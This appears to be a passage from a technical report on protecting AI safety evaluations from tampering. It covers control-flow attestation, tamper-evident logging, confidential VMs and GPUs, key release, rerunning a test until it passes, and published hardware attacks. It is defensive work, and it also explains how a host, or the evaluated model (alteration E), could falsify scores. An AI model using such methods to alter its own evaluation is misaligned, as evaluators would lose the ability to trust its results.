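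Separate hardware gives an outside evaluator independent evidence only if the evaluator can trust the card and its connection to the machine. A host that can open the server can remove the card or install it in a different machine. (Network taps, which monitor a data centre's traffic instead of its memory, come up in a later section.)

### Recording the path a program takes

An attacker can also make genuine code run in the wrong order. If a bug lets input overwrite memory, the attacker can use it to make the program jump between fragments of its own code, and every file and every page of machine code will still match its hash. *Control-flow attestation* records the path a program took and reports it to a remote verifier.

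*C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) introduced control-flow attestation for small embedded devices. A program consists of blocks of instructions that run from start to finish, joined by branches, calls and returns. Its *control-flow graph* maps these blocks and the permitted moves between them.

1. The verifier maps the program in advance and computes the hash that each valid path should produce.
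2. It sends the device a nonce and the name of the program to run.
3. At every branch, a component in an isolated part of the processor updates a running hash, Hᵢ = H(Hᵢ₋₁, Nᵢ), where Nᵢ identifies the block the program has just left.
4. When the program finishes, that component signs the result with the nonce, and the verifier looks it up among the valid hashes.

Every extra repetition of a loop would change the hash, so a program with loops would have an enormous number of valid hashes. C-FLAT avoids this by hashing each distinct path through a loop once and counting how often the program took it.

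Abera and colleagues tested this on the 13,000-instruction control program of a medical syringe pump. They corrupted a variable that set how much liquid to dispense. The program still followed only permitted paths, but it ran a loop the wrong number of times, so the verifier could detect the attack.

This worked because the verifier knew how much liquid it had requested. Suppose C-FLAT monitored a simple version of the scorer, which loops over 500 answers and takes one path for harmful answers and another for harmless ones. C-FLAT would report counts of 40 and 460 for the unaltered scorer. If someone raised the threshold in memory, C-FLAT would report 20 and 480, which is equally valid. The evaluator could detect the change only if they knew how many answers should have counted as harmful.

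When the pump delivered half a millilitre over an hour, C-FLAT added 1.2 seconds, or 0.03 percent. The percentage is small because the pump is slow. The added time grows in proportion to the number of branches, and each switch to the isolated part of a comparable processor takes about five microseconds. At one switch per branch, a program that took 100 million branches a second would need 500 seconds of switching for each second of work. Sending records in batches would reduce this, but Abera and colleagues warn that C-FLAT is "not meant for arbitrary complex applications".

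*LO-FAT* (2017) moves the recording into hardware, but like C-FLAT it misses attacks that change data without changing the path. *ScaRR* (2018) was the first scheme designed for complex systems, according to *ReCFA* (2021). Many recent schemes send the full list of branches instead of one hash, because a verifier cannot reconstruct a long path from a hash. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) describes designs that also pause the program until the verifier confirms it has received the list, so a compromised device cannot keep running while withholding the evidence.

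Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *SoK*, compare control-flow attestation with *control-flow integrity*, which blocks forbidden control transfers on the machine itself. They liken the two to measured boot and secure boot, respectively. Both methods need an accurate map of the program, and producing a strict map for complex software remains an open problem.

### Why Python and GPUs are hard to cover

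A Python harness is harder to map because the processor follows a path through the interpreter's code, not the script's. An altered scorer can therefore keep the interpreter on permitted paths, as the genuine scorer does. To detect the change, the verifier would need to map the script as well as the interpreter, and allow for differences in timing, network replies and model output.

The model usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU), which executes thousands of threads at once. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) describe *WarpGuard* as the first control-flow attestation system to cover both the main processor and the GPU. Since groups of 32 GPU threads normally execute the same instruction together, WarpGuard records one path per group and adds more when the threads diverge. It also records which GPU program the main processor launched and with what settings. Otherwise, an attacker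 could launch a different but genuine program, such as another model the system uses, and the main processor and GPU records would each look correct on their own.

Lindenmeier and colleagues tested eight image-processing models on a small computer made for robots and similar devices. The models ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when only function calls were recorded, and 15.5 to 120 times slower when every block of code was recorded. Special hardware can record branches on the main processor with less than 5 percent overhead, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent.

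WarpGuard's prototype caught a published attack that hijacks a GPU program's execution path, but it did not check the records it collected from the main processor, and a person had to inspect the record of GPU launches. PyTorch, a common framework for running AI models, can generate GPU code during a run, and a map made in advance does not cover that code. WarpGuard also depends on an untampered operating system and GPU driver, both of which the host controls. Even a perfect record of the execution path could miss changed weights, because GPU code can follow the same path while processing different numbers.

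### Making the run log tamper-evident

Someone may later edit the monitor's log. A hash chain makes changes to earlier entries detectable (see the section on reference values), but anyone who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recompute the chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity filter for AI agents, acknowledges that the filter's audit log has this weakness because the same administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it.

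One improvement is to add a secret key that changes after every entry. *EmLog* (2017) traces this idea to Schneier and Kelsey. The evaluator and the logging software share a starting key k₀. For each entry, the software computes a tag from the entry and the current key, then replaces the key with its hash, kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ), and erases the old one. Someone who steals the current key can forge later entries but cannot recover the earlier keys. Cryptographers call this property *forward integrity*.

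Suppose an intruder takes over the machine after question 300, when the log already has 26 harmful verdicts. The intruder can mark every remaining answer harmless but cannot change those 26, so the final rate is at least 26/500, or 5.2 percent, and the model still fails the developer's 5 percent limit. But a host that controls the machine from the start can read k₀ and forge the entire log.

Remote copies of the log entries, or of the latest hash, also limit what the host can change undetected, but only if an independent party holds them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that Amazon's CloudTrail protects cloud logs with hashes but requires trusting Amazon as the operator, which fails when the operator is a party to the dispute.

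Entries waiting for the next transfer are still exposed to tampering. *Accountability of Things* (2023) reduces this risk by starting each chain from a random value, sending that value to the remote server, and overwriting each old chain value on the device. Someone who breaks in between transfers then lacks the values needed to rewrite the waiting entries.

Detecting deletions from the end of the log requires a separate check, because the first 400 entries of a valid chain also form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* can check the log against a latest hash and an entry count stored elsewhere. Missing entries are easy to notice for a 500-question test because its length is known. But a safety filter may handle any number of requests in a month, so without a recent remote count, a shortened log could look like a complete log of fewer requests.

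Accidental data loss makes tampering harder to detect. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing systems lose a lot of data under heavy load and can locate tampering only roughly. The paper's system, Nitro, uses eBPF to record events without modifying the kernel and can detect tampering more precisely.

None of these methods ensures that a new entry is true. If the scorer was altered before the run, it writes 20 false verdicts, and the chain, the keys and the remote copies preserve them. If the log includes the model's full answers, the evaluator can still recover the correct count of 40 by scoring them again elsewhere. But if the kernel changed the answers before the harness recorded them, the log contains only the changed versions.

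## Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware protects from the machine's operating system and administrators. A *confidential virtual machine* is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. When the harness runs inside one, the host can still switch off the server, but the host's kernel and hypervisor can no longer read the scorer's memory, or change it without stopping the test.

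In a confidential virtual machine, the host's administrators can't change the scorer unnoticed after the machine has hashed it, which they can do under measured boot alone. The harness also sends its requests to a kernel from an image the evaluator approved, so the argument that software cannot certify itself on a hostile kernel no longer applies to the host.

### How the hardware shuts out the host

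Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) are designed to protect a virtual machine from a malicious hypervisor. The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs and which physical memory it gets, but cannot read the contents of that memory.

Each virtual machine has its own encryption key, which the chip generates and never reveals to the host. The processor works on unencrypted data internally and encrypts it before writing it to main memory. It also protects the contents of its registers whenever the virtual machine pauses. If the host tries to read the protected memory, it gets encrypted data on AMD chips and zeros on Intel chips.

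Encryption alone doesn't stop the host from substituting memory. The hypervisor controls the tables that connect a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory, so it could swap in another page (a 4-kilobyte block) or restore an old copy. SEV-SNP prevents this with the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner and expected address of every physical page. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, trace an attempted swap. Applied to the page that holds the scorer's threshold for "harmful", it would go like this:

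1. The genuine page X belongs to the virtual machine at address A, and the virtual machine's kernel has accepted it.
2. The host assigns page Y to the same address and redirects A to Y. The hardware marks every newly assigned page as not yet accepted.
3. The scorer reads from A. The processor finds that nobody has accepted Y and raises an exception instead of returning data.
4. The kernel knows it has already accepted a page at A, so it shuts down.

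The last step depends on the kernel. One that accepted the second page would let the host switch between X and Y at will, so the evaluator needs to know which kernel is running.

Intel TDX attaches an ownership bit to every 64 bytes of protected memory. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains that a write from outside the virtual machine clears this bit, and that the virtual machine shuts down permanently when it next reads from that location. An optional mode adds a 28-bit authentication code, which can also detect changes made directly to the memory hardware.

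With a confidential virtual machine, the evaluator does not have to trust the host's operating system, hypervisor or remote administrators. The trusted computing base (TCB) still includes the processor, its manufacturer's firmware and everything inside the virtual machine. On Intel processors it also includes the TDX Module, which manages the protected virtual machines. Intel publishes the module's source code, but Cheng and colleagues note that users have to trust that the signed binary matches it.

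Both makers also assume that the company housing the server will not physically attack the chip, which the next section examines. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology makes attacks harder but is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks.

### From launch to signed report

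On AMD chips, a separate processor called the Secure Processor handles the launch and signs the evidence.

1. The host supplies the virtual machine's starting image, which is not secret.
2. The Secure Processor adds the image page by page and updates the *launch measurement*, Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁, H(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ). Changing a byte, moving a page or loading the pages in a different order changes the final value.
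3. The launch ends, which fixes the measurement, and the virtual machine starts.
4. Software inside requests an attestation report over an encrypted channel and supplies 64 bytes of its own. These can hold a hash of the evaluator's nonce and the key for the connection.
5. The Secure Processor signs a report containing the launch measurement, the 64 bytes, the firmware versions and the launch settings.
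6. The evaluator checks the certificates back to AMD's root key, then checks each field.

The signing key depends on the chip's built-in secret and the firmware's version numbers. A firmware update therefore changes the key, and the evaluator can reject reports from firmware with known flaws. Cloud companies can instead use a key that AMD issues to them, so that the report doesn't reveal which chip produced it.

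The evaluator needs to check more than the signature. For example, if the launch settings show that debugging is on, the host can read the protected memory through the chip's own firmware, even though the signature and launch measurement are correct.

In a typical direct boot on SEV-SNP, the launch measurement covers the virtual firmware, the kernel and its command line, the initial processor state, and the initial ramdisk, which is a small starting file system. It doesn't cover files that the machine later loads from a disk. If the harness is on an ordinary virtual disk, the host can edit the scorer without changing the measurement.

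The simplest fix is to put the harness in the initial ramdisk. For a larger image, the evaluator can use dm-verity, a Linux feature that uses a Merkle tree to check each block of a read-only disk as the kernel reads it. The tree's root hash goes on the kernel's command line, which the launch measurement covers. If someone edits the scorer, reading it causes an error, and replacing the root hash to match the edited disk changes the measurement.

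SEV-SNP can also reject a wrong image before it runs. The evaluator signs the expected measurement in advance, and the Secure Processor will not start an image with a different measurement. The host could leave out the signed measurement, but the evaluator would notice because the attestation report identifies the key that authorised the launch.

TDX follows a similar sequence, but its launch measurement, MRTD, normally covers only the virtual firmware. Signing also takes an extra step. The processor first produces a report that only the same machine can check. An Intel program called the Quoting Enclave then checks the report and signs a version that outsiders can check, using a key that traces back to Intel's certificates.

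### Recording what happens after launch

Each TDX virtual machine has four *run-time measurement registers*. They start at zero, and software inside the machine can only extend them, as with a TPM's registers. By convention, the firmware records its settings in the first register and the kernel, boot parameters and initial ramdisk in the second. The third is for software that the operating system loads later, and the fourth is reserved. A verifier that checks only MRTD, and not these registers, would accept a machine with an altered kernel or an altered harness in the initial ramdisk.

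SEV-SNP has no equivalent registers, but the virtual machine can include a *virtual TPM*, software that behaves like the chip. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes one that runs at the highest of SEV-SNP's four internal privilege levels, out of reach of the virtual machine's own kernel. The launch measurement covers the virtual TPM's code, and the signed report contains a hash of its key. IMA can then use the virtual TPM to record individual files, as it uses the chip on a physical server.

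However, ANSSI warns that cloud companies typically supply the virtual firmware and the virtual TPM, and that the attestation report may not include measurements of every layer. An evaluator who can't inspect those parts still has to trust the host for them, even though they run inside the protected machine.

Run-time registers contain only what software records in them, and nothing rehashes the memory automatically. As with a TPM, code can therefore change after it is loaded without the registers changing. If a process inside the virtual machine changes the scorer after launch, later reports will still show the original measurements.

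The harness can still use a report to protect its result. When it finishes, it hashes the full log and requests a report with that hash in the 64-byte field. If the log has 40 harmful verdicts and the host later changes the number to 20, the log will no longer match the signed hash. The report proves that software in the measured machine committed to that log, but not that the log is correct.

### SGX and Nitro Enclaves

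Intel's older design, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), came out in 2015 and protects an *enclave*, which is part of a single process. The developer puts sensitive code in the enclave and leaves the rest of the program outside. This can keep the trusted computing base (TCB) small, because the enclave contains no operating system.

But the enclave still relies on the host's kernel for files and network connections. If only the scorer runs in an enclave, the host can't rewrite the scorer's memory but can still give it a false file of answers (alteration D), so the scorer would need a way to authenticate the file. A confidential virtual machine has its own kernel to handle files and network connections.

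Splitting a program this way also takes work. Developers have built frameworks that put a whole application in an enclave, but ANSSI points out that this loses the advantage of a small TCB. It adds that SGX performs poorly for programs that use a lot of memory or I/O, and doesn't support GPUs. SGX remains relevant because TDX's Quoting Enclave is an SGX enclave.

Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are small virtual machines isolated from a customer's ordinary virtual machine. An enclave can communicate with the outside only through a local channel to that machine. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes the build process. The developer packages the program as a container, converts it to an enclave image and measures the image, so that signed evidence can later show which image is running.

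Nitro's isolation comes from Amazon's own hypervisor and hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that Amazon designed the system to keep its own operators out and that a third party reviewed it, but that outsiders find such restrictions hard to verify. Nitro therefore suits an evaluator who trusts Amazon but not the developer renting its servers.

### Adding the GPU

An ordinary GPU is outside the protected virtual machine, so the host could read the questions and weights on their way to the card or change the answers on their way back. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, was its first to offer a protected mode. This mode works only with a protected environment on the CPU, such as TDX or SEV-SNP.

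1. The GPU starts in confidential mode and runs only firmware that passes a signature check.
2. The GPU and its driver inside the virtual machine agree on a shared secret and derive session keys from it.
3. The GPU produces its own attestation report. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), it signs this with a key derived from identities embedded in the chip.
4. Commands, GPU programs and data then cross the link in encrypted and authenticated form. They pass through a buffer in ordinary memory, where the host can see only encrypted data.

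The GPU's report covers its identity and firmware, but not which AI model it runs. The weights come from the virtual machine, so the evaluator relies on measured software inside the virtual machine to hash them before loading and record the hash in a run-time register.

The evaluator also needs evidence from both the CPU and the GPU. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that combines TDX with one H100 for private use of language models. Software in the virtual machine collects a report from each chip and sends both to an Intel service, which checks them and issues one signed token. The user's program checks the token's signature, the firmware and debugging settings of both chips, and a hash of the key that will encrypt the prompt. It sends the prompt only if every check passes.

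Some of these checks are too lenient for a distrustful evaluator. The client accepts a processor whose firmware has the status "out of date". The detailed list of checks includes MRTD but none of the run-time registers, although the security analysis assumes that the client would detect a changed kernel. An evaluator adapting the design should require both current firmware and the expected run-time register values.

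Many models need several GPUs, which exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Hopper does not protect NVLink, so protected H100s have to communicate through the main processor. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink. *OpenPcc* describes the H100's own memory as encrypted, but *Confidential LLM Inference* says it is not and that Blackwell adds this protection.

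### What protection costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared protected and unprotected runs on the same server, which had Intel processors and eight Blackwell GPUs. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they are independent of NVIDIA but have an interest in the results. The *OpenPcc* figures compare an 8-billion-parameter model running on one H100 with and without protection, using the same serving set-up.

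| Set-up | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Blackwell, 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% lower throughput |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% lower throughput |
| Blackwell, one GPU, standard serving software | About 35–39% |
| Blackwell, training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| H100, *OpenPcc*, median | 6.7% longer wait for the first word, 3.8% slower generation after that |

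Asad and Grunseid found that protection hardly affected the GPU's calculations, and that most of the slowdown came from communication. Sending one piece of work to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. In a synthetic test that sent about 181 pieces of work for each step of text generation, each step took 2.4 times as long with protection. When the software bundled all the work into one submission, the step took only 4 percent longer, which explains why the standard software did so badly.

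Short requests also slow down proportionally more. In the *OpenPcc* test with the shortest prompt and one request at a time, the wait for the first word was 28.9 percent longer. Collecting and checking the reports took about two seconds, but the client could reuse the result for several minutes.

These slowdowns would rarely prevent anyone from running the 500-question test. If it normally takes an hour, a 3 percent loss of throughput adds about two minutes and a 40 percent loss adds 40. A permanent safety filter would run slower on every request. Protected mode also disables NVIDIA's detailed profiling tools, which could leak data, so the evaluator can see less of what the GPU is doing.

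### Releasing keys only to an approved machine

An evaluator who checks the report after the test can reject a bad score, but by then an altered harness may have copied the questions. *Attestation-gated key release* puts the check first. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it for model weights and user data, and the same steps work for test items:

1. The evaluator encrypts the 500 questions and the developer encrypts the weights, each with its own key. The host stores both encrypted files.
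2. The confidential virtual machine starts, creates a temporary key pair, and requests reports on the processor and the GPU. The processor's report includes a hash of the temporary public key.
3. The machine sends the evidence to two key services, one for each party. Each service compares it with the agreed reference values.
4. If everything matches, each service encrypts its key with the temporary public key. Only the machine that created the key pair can decrypt the result.
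5. The machine decrypts the questions and weights in protected memory and runs the test.

If the host has altered the scorer in the image, the measurements don't match in step 3 and neither service releases its key, so the altered harness never receives the test items or the weights. The host can still run the altered harness on its own questions, but it can't get a genuine report that attributes the result to the approved image.

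The evaluator and the developer have to approve the same image, because the evaluator wants to know that the scorer is genuine and the developer wants to know that the harness won't leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if one party controls the build, the others can't be sure what it added. Reproducible builds solve this problem.

Security also depends on where the key service runs. A cloud company's own service is convenient and may already support attestation, but someone who takes over the customer's administrator account can edit the release policy and decrypt everything without attestation. The evaluator can avoid this by running the service on its own computer, but it then has to protect the keys and write a correct verifier. ANSSI says that mature software combining attestation with key release is still lacking.

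A key service also lets the evaluator count attempts. If the image keeps the key only in memory and runs the test once per launch, the service must release the key again for every new attempt. The evaluator could then tell from its log whether the host ran the test five times and reported only the lowest score.

### Changes from outside and from inside

The table assumes that the hardware is sound, that the measurements cover the whole harness, and that both parties release keys only after checking the measurements. "Inside" means software running in the same virtual machine as the scorer.

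| Alteration | By the host from outside | By software inside |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Scorer's file edited | The measurement or disk check fails | Possible if the file is writable; IMA can record it at the next load |
| (B) Library inserted at start-up | As for A, if the image also fixes the start-up settings | Possible with control over how the harness starts; IMA can record the library |
| (C) Code changed in memory | The hardware blocks the change or the machine stops | Possible with enough privilege; later reports look the same |
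| (D) False answers from the kernel | A modified kernel changes the measurements | Possible after taking over the kernel, perhaps without a trace |
| (E) Change by the model | Does not apply | Any of the above that the model's access allows |

The host can also produce the effect of D through the virtual disk and the network, which it still supplies. If the harness saves the model's answers to an ordinary virtual disk and reads them back for scoring, the host can replace the file in between, and a genuine kernel will pass the false version to a genuine scorer. Encryption with an authentication code would detect a forged file, but the host could still return an older genuine one. For 500 text answers, it is easier to keep everything in protected memory until the scorer has finished.

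To deal with E, the model's code should run in a different virtual machine from the scorer. This second machine should also be confidential, because otherwise the host can change the files and command results that the model sees there. The harness then has to attest the second machine and encrypt the connection between the two.

The hypervisor can't read an SEV-SNP virtual machine's memory, but a runtime monitor can run inside the virtual machine, at the highest of SEV-SNP's internal privilege levels. From there it can inspect the kernel, which runs at a lower level and can't change the monitor. The launch measurement would cover the monitor's code, so the evaluator could confirm that the host hadn't removed it. The monitor would still have to find the scoring function among raw bytes, as a hypervisor monitor does, and it would add code to the TCB.

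## What a valid attestation report can miss

A false score can come with a genuine attestation report. The report covers what a confidential virtual machine measured, but the machine usually reads unmeasured data too, and the host still supplies its disks, network and power. A host can also repeat an honest test until it gets a score it likes. The evidence depends on the chip that signs it, and researchers have broken the protection on several kinds of chip since 2024.

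### Inputs that nobody measured

Meta's Private Processing runs AI features on WhatsApp messages without showing the messages to Meta. It uses AMD SEV-SNP virtual machines and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Meta hired Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists the 28 they found, eight of high severity. The auditors assumed an attacker inside Meta who might have physical access to the servers, so the audit covers much of what a dishonest host could do to an evaluator.

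One serious weakness involved environment variables. After the launch measurement, each virtual machine copied configuration files from a disk image that the host supplied. One file set the environment variables for a program with administrator rights, and the host could have used a variable to make that program load extra code. The launch measurement would not have changed, so users' phones would still have trusted the machine. In the 500-question test, the same weakness would let the host insert the library in alteration B. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variables and limits each value to 50 characters, with almost no punctuation.

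Another weakness involved ACPI tables, which the hypervisor gives a virtual machine at start-up to describe its hardware. The launch measurement didn't cover these tables, which can contain small programs for the kernel to run. A malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device whose program read and changed protected memory. Meta's new boot loader checks the tables against a hash that is part of the launch measurement.

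Feature flags, which switch parts of a program on or off, can also fail to work as intended. Meta's system had a flag that should have blocked requests to the model unless it was set to 1, but one part of the code printed an error message and then processed the request anyway. A measurement would have recorded the flag's value correctly, but that value didn't determine what the program did. An evaluator therefore has to measure every flag and start-up argument and test what each one does.

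Programs can also fetch code after start-up. Meta was considering a design that would load applications separately into a running virtual machine. Hess and colleagues warned that a malicious application could escape its container and make the machine report false measurements for that application. They recommended checking each application package against a public log and refusing to load any without a valid entry. A harness that downloads its scorer, or the prompt for a judging model, needs the same check.

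Meta's hashes for prompts and weights covered the contents of each file but not its name, so an insider could have renamed files to make the system use a different prompt without changing the overall hash. Meta had not fixed this by the final review and was relying on code review and access controls in the meantime.

Other weaknesses were in the checks on the evidence itself:

| Missing check | What it would have allowed | Meta's fix |
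|---|---|---|
| Does the firmware's reported version match AMD's certificate? | Old firmware with known flaws could pass as current | The phone compares the two |
| Is the attestation report new? | Someone who stole one machine's connection key could reuse its report indefinitely | Each report includes a nonce from the phone |
| Which public log lists this software? | An insider could register an altered image in a test log that nobody monitored | The phone accepts only approved logs |
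| Is the GPU genuine and in protected mode? | A fake device could pose as the GPU and copy the data | The virtual machine checks the GPU's report before starting the main service |

The nonce prevents replay, but not the relay attacks that researchers later found in the same system.

According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta fixed 16 of the problems before launch and partly fixed four. Two of those four were high-severity. One was that outsiders could not rebuild the virtual machine's image from source code, and the other was that phones had accepted a report from any genuine AMD chip, whether or not Meta owned it. Meta now publishes a list of its authorised machines, but outsiders can't confirm that nobody has tampered with the chips in those machines.

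Trail of Bits considers these problems implementation mistakes rather than flaws in the idea of a TEE, and thinks other systems are likely to repeat them. A second audit, by NCC Group (2025), took 115 person-days and, according to heise online's *Writing Help*, found unnecessary network interfaces, which a compromised host could have used to extract data.

*Negative testing*, which means giving a system bad inputs and confirming that it rejects them, would have revealed many of the mistakes. For example, an evaluator could ask the host to launch a harness with one altered file, then confirm that the key service refuses to release the questions.

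### What the host still supplies

A confidential virtual machine gets the date from outside. Meta's machines copied the settings for their clock service from the host. A false date could make an expired certificate look valid, so Hess and colleagues recommend using the time from the user's device for one of the checks on the GPU. An evaluator can do the same, and can record when each part of the log arrives instead of relying on the log's timestamps.

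The host also carries the network traffic. Encryption hides the content of an answer but not its length, and Meta had not fixed this leak by the final review. If the model and the harness run on separate machines, the host could guess that short answers are refusals and long ones are harmful. If the harness also counts an unanswered question as harmless, the host could delay some of the long answers until they time out, and reduce the count of harmful answers from 40 to 20 without altering any code. The harness should pad answers to a standard length and should never score a missing answer as harmless.

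Disks are vulnerable to *rollback*, in which the host restores an old copy. For example, a harness might keep a counter on an encrypted disk and refuse to run more than once. If the host copies the disk before the run and restores it afterwards, the disk decrypts normally and the counter shows no runs. A virtual TPM that saves its state on the host's disk has the same weakness. To prevent this, the evaluator can keep the counter on its own computer, or store the hash of the latest disk contents there and have the harness reject any disk that doesn't match.

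A host can also return to an old version of the software. Meta's log entries originally never expired, so an insider could have launched an approved image with a flaw that Meta had since fixed. Entries for these images now expire after three weeks.

Finally, the host can switch the machine off at any time. One aborted run does little harm, but a host that can stop and restart the test as often as it likes can choose among the results.

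### Running the test until it passes

A model's answers vary between runs, so the host can repeat an unmodified test and report only the lowest count. Every attestation report still passes because all the code is genuine.

Suppose the model passes if it gives at most 25 harmful answers to the 500 questions, which is 5 percent. If each answer is harmful with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that a single run passes is

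p = Σ C(500, k) · rᵏ · (1 − r)⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 25

The chance that at least one of n runs passes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of runs | True rate 6% | True rate 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 49% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 67% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 89% | 5.7% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 44% |

Repetition helps a borderline model much more than one that is well over the limit. The figures are also upper bounds, because real questions differ in how likely they are to draw a harmful answer. If 40 questions always draw one and the other 460 never do, the count will be 40 every time.

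Rollback makes repetition far more effective. Suppose the harness saves its progress after every 50 questions so that it can resume after a crash. A host that knew the number of harmful answers in each batch could run every batch three times and keep the run with the fewest. This takes as much computing as three full runs, but the model with a true rate of 8 percent would average about 24 harmful answers and pass roughly 60 percent of the time, instead of 1.7 percent. The host might learn the counts from a progress display or estimate them from the length of the answers.

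To prevent this, the evaluator and the host can commit to the runs in advance. Before the first run, they sign and publish:

- the number of runs, an identifier for each one, and the hash of the model's weights;
- the random seed for each run, if the software can reproduce its output from a seed;
- the rule for combining results, such as taking the average of all runs;
- the rule for a run that stops early.

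The key service releases the questions only once per identifier, so an extra run can't decrypt them. If a machine crashes, the host has to ask for permission to restart, and the published result includes a record of the crash. Counting every unfinished run as a failure would be stricter but would also penalise hosts for genuine faults.

A model with a true rate of 6 percent would average 5 percent or less over ten committed runs only about 0.1 percent of the time. If the host could instead pick the best of the ten, the model would pass 89 percent of the time.

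The harness should also encrypt its results so that only the evaluator can read them until every run has finished. Otherwise, the host would know which runs are worth aborting. None of this stops a developer from rehearsing on similar questions of its own before it commits.

### Software attacks on the chip's protection

The chip is meant to keep the host out of the protected memory, but researchers keep finding ways for a malicious hypervisor to get around this protection without anyone opening the server.

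Some of these attacks only observe, using *side channels*, which leak information through effects such as timing or patterns of memory use. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a research tool that traces which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine accesses. AMD considers such techniques outside the scope of SEV-SNP and recommends that developers write programs whose behaviour doesn't reveal secrets. That's difficult for language models. Hess and colleagues found that the code that splits a message into tokens, the units a model processes, accesses memory in a pattern that depends on the text. They didn't try to exploit this, but a similar leak could expose secret test items.

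Other attacks change what happens inside the virtual machine. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* describes Heckler, in which the hypervisor sends false interrupts to alter a program's data and the order in which it runs. Heckler affected both AMD and Intel chips. The attacks published in 2026 have mostly targeted AMD:

- StackWarp (January) affects processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and lets an attacker run code inside a confidential virtual machine, as Kovacs (2026), in *New ‘StackWarp’ Attack Threatens Confidential VMs on AMD Processors*, reports.
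- Fabricked (April) exploits the way the chip sets up its memory connections at start-up. According to Tom's Hardware, it gives the host full access to protected memory and can forge attestation reports, and it worked every time.
- Mior and Skyfall both require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the server's BIOS firmware. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AMD's first fixes date from August, but that AMD plans to deliver the full firmware to server makers only in November and December.
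- Staleus makes the security processor and the main cores see different versions of the same memory. *Third Interconnect Attack to Break AMD SEV-SNP* describes how this lets a hypervisor read and change a virtual machine that has passed attestation.

The Hacker News also reported an attack called DDRop in September 2026, which affects both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

Requiring current firmware usually stops a published software attack, but the fix may arrive months after the research, and a host could know about a flaw before anyone publishes it.

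### Attacks on the memory hardware

The memory modules that hold the encrypted data are separate parts that anyone with physical access to the server can reach. Four attacks from 2024 and 2025 exploit this, and all of them require physical access at some point. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

| Attack | Protection affected | Access and cost | Attestation keys recovered? | Makers' response |
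|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | One change to a memory module; about $10 | None reported | Firmware fix from AMD |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Brief access to the motherboard; under €50 | Intel acknowledges that SGX keys are at risk | Out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Access to the server; under $1,000 | Yes | Out of scope |
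| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Access to the server and control of its operating system; under $1,000 | Yes for Intel; on AMD, other signing keys from inside a virtual machine | Out of scope |

BadRAM used a memory module that reported a false size, which caused the processor to expose encrypted data, according to SecurityWeek. After this physical change, an attacker could carry out the rest of the attack remotely. Kaspersky reports that AMD's fix covers its third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors, and that Intel TDX appears to have already had a similar check.

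Battering RAM, an attack by some of the same researchers, got past those fixes with a small device between the processor and the memory. KU Leuven, whose researchers led the work, says the attack shows that the underlying hardware is still vulnerable. The researchers told SecurityWeek that a rogue cloud employee or someone who tampers with memory modules during manufacture or shipping could carry it out. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which appears to concern the same attack, rules out a fix.

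WireTap extracted an Intel attestation key only by reading memory traffic. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to the newer DDR5 memory and took keys from an Intel machine that Intel's own service rated as fully up to date. Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for reading memory traffic at about $170,000, but the TEE.fail team built theirs from second-hand parts. An article quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack.

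WireTap and TEE.fail work because the memory encryption is *deterministic*, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted value. An observer can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it, and the pattern of repeats can reveal a key. Intel's earlier SGX design for PCs avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version protects up to a terabyte. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

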